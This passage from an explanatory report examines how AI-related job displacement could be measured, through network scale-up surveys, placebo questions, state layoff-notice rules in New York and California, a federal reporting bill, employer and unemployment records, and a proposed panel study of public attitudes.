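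**Not knowing the reason.** The woman who sees Ruth at choir may never have heard about the software. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by interviewing people who lost their jobs. They might ask Ruth how many nurses she knows, and how many of them know why she left the insurer. The group Ruth is asked about has to be about as well informed as the general public, so her former colleagues would be a bad choice. Feehan and Salganik warn that people tend to overestimate how much others know about them. If Ruth does this, the corrected estimate will be too low.

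**False attribution.** Ruth can't be sure whether the insurer would have kept her if it had never bought the software. So even if all her acquaintances repeated her account perfectly, the method would measure worker-attributed loss, not displacement. Earlier researchers worried mostly about missing reports because people who inject drugs, for example, know that they do but often hide it. Feehan and Salganik worked out how false reports bias the estimate, but couldn't find a practical way to collect everything the full correction needs. The method also misses people like the graduate whom the insurer never hired.

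**Uneven mixing.** Suppose 20 respondents live near the insurer's closed office and each report 15 people. They would supply half of the 600 reports, although they make up only 1% of the sample. A survey that happened to include 10 or 40 such respondents would give a very different answer. In simulations described in *Estimating population size using the network scale up method* (2013), a statistical model that allowed for uneven mixing reduced the basic method's average error by a modest 12%. No model can correct for every possible network. *Error Bounds for the Network Scale-Up Method* (2024) proves that in the worst case, any estimate's error grows with the square root of the population, even if researchers interview everyone.

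Even interviewing everyone can produce a wrong estimate. As an extreme example, suppose all 10,000 residents of a town know the local radio host, and she is the only one who has lost a job to AI. Each resident reports knowing one displaced worker. If they each know 300 people, the basic estimate is that one in 300 residents is displaced, or about 33 people. Few real networks are this lopsided, but a well-known person's layoff could still inflate the estimate to a lesser degree.

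### Asking about a cause that hardly exists

Researchers can learn about false reports from a placebo question, which asks about a cause they know to be negligible. They could ask a randomly chosen half of the sample how many people they know who lost a job because a quantum computer took over the work. Quantum computers are in the news but have replaced almost no workers. If these respondents make 75 reports, the whole sample would probably have made about 150. At least 150 of the 600 reports about AI may therefore come from careless answers or a general readiness to blame new technology. Subtracting 150 leaves 450, or 0.075%.

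This correction is probably too small. News reports and employers often blame AI for layoffs, but they don't blame quantum computers, so people are likely to make more false reports about AI. A second placebo question could ask about jobs lost in 2021 to chatbots like ChatGPT, which OpenAI didn't release until late 2022. Some respondents will get the year wrong and report a more recent layoff, so this question might overstate false reports. The quantum question would tend to understate them, so the two together would give a rough range.

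### What employers tell state governments

New York was the first state to ask employers whether technology had contributed to a mass layoff. Since March 2025, according to the National Law Review, the state's notice form has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation", and an employer that ticks it must name the technology. A little over a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had blamed AI or automation. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, also reported that no employer had cited AI in a notice.

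If 5% of the 160 companies had been replacing workers with AI, and all of those had ticked the box, the chance of seeing no ticks would be 0.95¹⁶⁰, or less than one in 3,000. If the true share was 1%, the chance would be about one in five. So if the companies answered honestly, the result is consistent with a true share of up to about 2%, but not much more.

In public, however, employers cited AI for 21% of the job cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2026. The two records don't strictly conflict, because a few very large employers can account for much of that 21%, and many of them cut jobs outside New York. But naming AI publicly can impress investors, while ticking a box on a state form gains a company nothing and may attract unwelcome attention. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the checkbox will mean little without clear guidance on what counts and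 whether companies must answer.

The notices would leave out many job losses even if every employer answered honestly. SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* says that New York's rule applies to companies with at least 50 employees when they lay off at least 25 workers or a third of the staff at one site. The federal rule starts at 100 employees and 50 layoffs at one location. If a large insurer in New York let only Ruth go, it wouldn't have to file a notice.

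California's SB 951 requires more detail. If AI or other automation caused layoffs "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must say in its layoff notice which job functions it will automate (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026). The state will publish a summary every quarter. A list of functions is easier to check than a tick in a box, because former employees can say whether software took over that work. However, the law doesn't take effect until July 2027, and Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that it leaves the existing size thresholds and penalties unchanged. The penalty for failing to give a required notice is at most $500 a day.

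The legislature also removed a provision in earlier drafts that required employers to notify the state when AI led them to stop hiring. The final law only calls for a state department to report on AI and hiring by January 2028. Since the ADP payroll records suggest that AI has affected hiring more than layoffs, California's quarterly totals could stay near zero while office jobs become harder for young people to get.

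Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to disclose whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technology, but the requirement is too recent to judge. New York's legislature has passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act. According to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), the bill would make listed corporations and businesses with more than 50 employees report every year on workers displaced by AI, hours reduced, vacancies left unfilled and jobs created. Hours matter because an employer can cut a claims processor from five days to three without laying anyone off. In August 2026, the bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it.

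### The federal reporting bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) in November 2025. It would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter. The department would decide which private companies to include. Each employer would have to count:

- people it laid off because AI replaced or automated their functions
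- people it hired because it had adopted AI
- positions it decided not to refill because AI had taken over their functions
- people it was retraining because of AI

The count of unfilled positions improves on layoff notices. If Ruth's insurer is publicly traded, it would have to report her retired colleague's vacancy, so the job that the graduate never got would appear in a government statistic. But the bill covers only positions that someone held during the previous quarter. A growing company that bought software instead of creating 50 new jobs would not have to report those jobs.

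The wording also excludes layoffs made only to free up money for computing equipment, so the figures would match the definition of displacement better than Challenger's count of announced layoffs does.

The main weakness is that employers would still judge the cause themselves. The bill counts a layoff if it is "substantially due" to AI, but doesn't define "substantially" or specify how to estimate what would have happened without the software. It also sets no penalty for a false report. Some companies lose work to AI without using it themselves. If a translation agency closes because its customers now use ChatGPT, AI has displaced its translators, but the agency might not report this because it hasn't automated anything.

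The bill's supporters don't agree on what the reports would show. Giella quotes Hawley as saying AI "is already replacing American workers". Sara Jacobs, who cosponsored the House version introduced in June 2026, said nobody yet knows when, how or how much AI will change the workforce. A draft from the Office of Rep. Horsford (2026) uses the same "substantially due" test. Neither version of the bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse when Congress ends in January 2027.

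### Business surveys and unemployment records

The Hawley-Warner bill would let the Labor Department collect the reports through an existing survey run by the department or the Census Bureau. The Office of Sen. Warner (2026) says that in the spring he also urged both agencies to expand their data on AI and jobs. A survey could include small and private employers, and a promise of confidentiality would give respondents less reason to exaggerate or keep quiet.

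Existing surveys each provide part of the data researchers need. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and the Labor Department's monthly survey counts hires and layoffs. But neither shows whether AI has displaced any workers.

A better survey would ask insurers how many people process claims, how many claims they handle, and what share of the decisions software drafts, rather than asking employers to name a cause. Researchers could then compare insurers that adopted the software early with similar ones that adopted it late. Employers have less reason to misreport these facts than their reasons for layoffs, and the comparison would also detect reduced hiring. Early adopters may differ from the others in ways that affect staffing, so the researchers would need several years of data from before either group bought the software.

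Unemployment-insurance records, which come from laid-off workers' benefit claims and employers' wage reports, cover far more people than any survey. But claims offices collect information to decide whether someone is entitled to benefits, so the records may not show whether software now does that person's old job. They also miss people who never claim, graduates who haven't yet had a job, and most freelancers, so a writer who loses her clients to ChatGPT may not appear in them.

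The records would be most useful combined with the survey of employers. If researchers knew when each insurer adopted the software, they could use wage reports to follow its employees for years, including those who left quietly or took worse-paid work elsewhere. Statistics Denmark was able to link people's jobs, families and survey answers in this way for Alt and colleagues. In the United States, the states hold the unemployment records, so researchers would need permission from many agencies.

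### How fear changes the number of jobs

No set of measurements can separate actual and perceived harm completely, because people act on what they believe. A claims processor who expects to lose her job has good reason to put off buying a car. Even moderate caution of this kind could have a noticeable effect. If, to use invented figures, a tenth of workers cut their spending by 5%, total spending by workers would fall by about 0.5%. Car dealers and restaurants might then need fewer staff, even though no software does those people's work.

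Fear can also change which careers people choose. Suppose accounting students switch to nursing because they expect AI to take over bookkeeping. Employment of young accountants will fall, even if no firm has replaced one with AI. In a comparison between exposed and less exposed occupations, this fall would look like harm from AI, even though the students' expectations caused it. Some of the employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers could have arisen this way, but it's impossible to tell how much from their records.

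In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) tested whether news about displacement changes what managers plan to do. In November 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned them to watch one of three two-minute videos. The first summarized evidence that AI displaces workers, the second evidence that it raises productivity, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

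One might expect managers who hear that AI can replace staff to buy more AI and hire fewer people. The managers who watched the displacement video instead pulled back on both:

| Index | Effect of the displacement video | Managers below the neutral group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to adopt AI, and willingness to argue for it | 0.4–0.5 standard deviations lower | About 67%, compared with 50% |
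| Plans for staff numbers | 0.2 standard deviations lower | About 58%, compared with 50% |
| Willingness to argue for hiring and against layoffs | No detectable change | Not reported |

The video made managers think AI was both riskier and less beneficial. These two changes contributed about equally to the drop in their plans to adopt AI, but did not explain the drop in their staffing plans. Managers who had expected to hire more people reacted more strongly. The productivity video had no clear effect on average, probably because over 70% of managers felt positive about AI before the experiment and only 13% expected it to displace labor.

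If managers act on these plans, news about displacement would slow the adoption of AI and prevent some of the predicted displacement, but it would also discourage hiring and reduce the number of jobs even where AI does none of the work. A manager who leaves a post empty until she sees what AI can do has not displaced anyone, but the applicant still doesn't get the job. In payroll records, that vacancy would look the same as one that software had filled.

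The experiment measured managers' staffing plans rather than their actual decisions. Managers answered straight after the video, and some may have given the answer that seemed most responsible. Battiston and colleagues found that the effects of their political statements had disappeared two months later, and the video's effects could disappear too. The managers also came from an online panel whose members tend to be comfortable with technology. The fall in staffing plans came mainly from the Americans, though the difference between countries shrank when Merritt and colleagues adjusted for managers' circumstances and existing plans. A follow-up should check how many people these managers hired over the next year.

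### A survey that follows the same people

A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could show how much of a rise in demand for restriction comes from personal losses, acquaintances' losses, news and forecasts. Researchers might interview 10,000 adults, including retired people and students, every three months for two years. Each interview would begin with separate questions about restriction and compensation, so that later questions about layoffs couldn't influence the answers. It would then ask about the respondent's own job, job losses among acquaintances, the share of workers nationwide the respondent believes have lost jobs, and the share they expect to lose jobs in the future.

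In simplified form, the researchers would estimate:

change in support for restriction = a × own job loss + b × acquaintances' job losses + c × news + d × forecasts + interview-date effect + error

Here a, b, c and d measure how much each experience changes support. Measuring changes removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as a lifelong dislike of technology. But a person who becomes worried about AI may start reading more about it and asking friends why they lost their jobs, so each experience needs its own comparison.

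**Personal loss.** If 1% of the panel lost a job to AI each year, there would be only about 100 cases, and the margin of error for the change in their support would be about ten points. At 0.1% there would be ten cases, too few to learn anything. The researchers should recruit extra people in occupations exposed to AI, both at companies that have just bought AI software and at similar companies that haven't. With consent, they could check reported job losses against wage records.

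**Acquaintances.** At the first interview, respondents would list where their friends and relatives work. If one of those employers later made cuts and blamed AI, the researchers would compare respondents who had listed it with those who had listed a similar employer that made no cuts. Because respondents would make the lists before the layoffs, those who were worried couldn't later add cases by searching their memories. The researchers would also ask for the month and employer of each job loss a respondent heard about, so that they could count several stories about the same job loss only once.

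**News and forecasts.** The interview-date effect would absorb any story that reached everybody at once, so the researchers need to vary what members read. They could send randomly chosen members a weekly email for six months. One group would receive real reports of layoffs, another experts' forecasts, a third both, and a fourth news on an unrelated subject. This would be closer to ordinary life than a single paragraph in a survey, though people may read emails from researchers unusually carefully.

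The researchers would then multiply each effect by the share of adults it reached. Suppose support for restriction rose by six points over the two years:

| Experience | Adults reached | Effect on those reached | Contribution to the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own job loss | 1% | +15 points | 0.15 points |
| Acquaintance's job loss | 20% | +5 points | 1.0 point |
| News of layoffs | 60% | +3 points | 1.8 points |
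| Forecasts | 40% | +2 points | 0.8 points |

In this invented case, losing a job changes a person's views far more than anything else, but it explains almost none of the national rise because it happens to so few people. The four experiences together account for 3.75 of the six points. The other 2.25 could come from electricity prices, party loyalty or concerns about AI unrelated to work.

The contributions add up only if the experiences don't affect one another. A woman may blame AI for her friend's layoff because she has just read about Block, so both the friend and the news contributed. The group that received both layoff reports and forecasts would show whether the two reinforce each other. The researchers could also compare the effect of a friend's layoff between people who received the layoff reports and people who didn't.

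The panel would explain changes in demand for regulation better than the demand that existed before it began. Most Americans already wanted more regulation in 2025, and later interviews can't reconstruct how each of them came to want it. Answering questions about AI and jobs for two years could also make the members more worried than other people. To check for this, the researchers should ask a new group of adults the same questions in each round and see whether the regular members' answers diverge from theirs.
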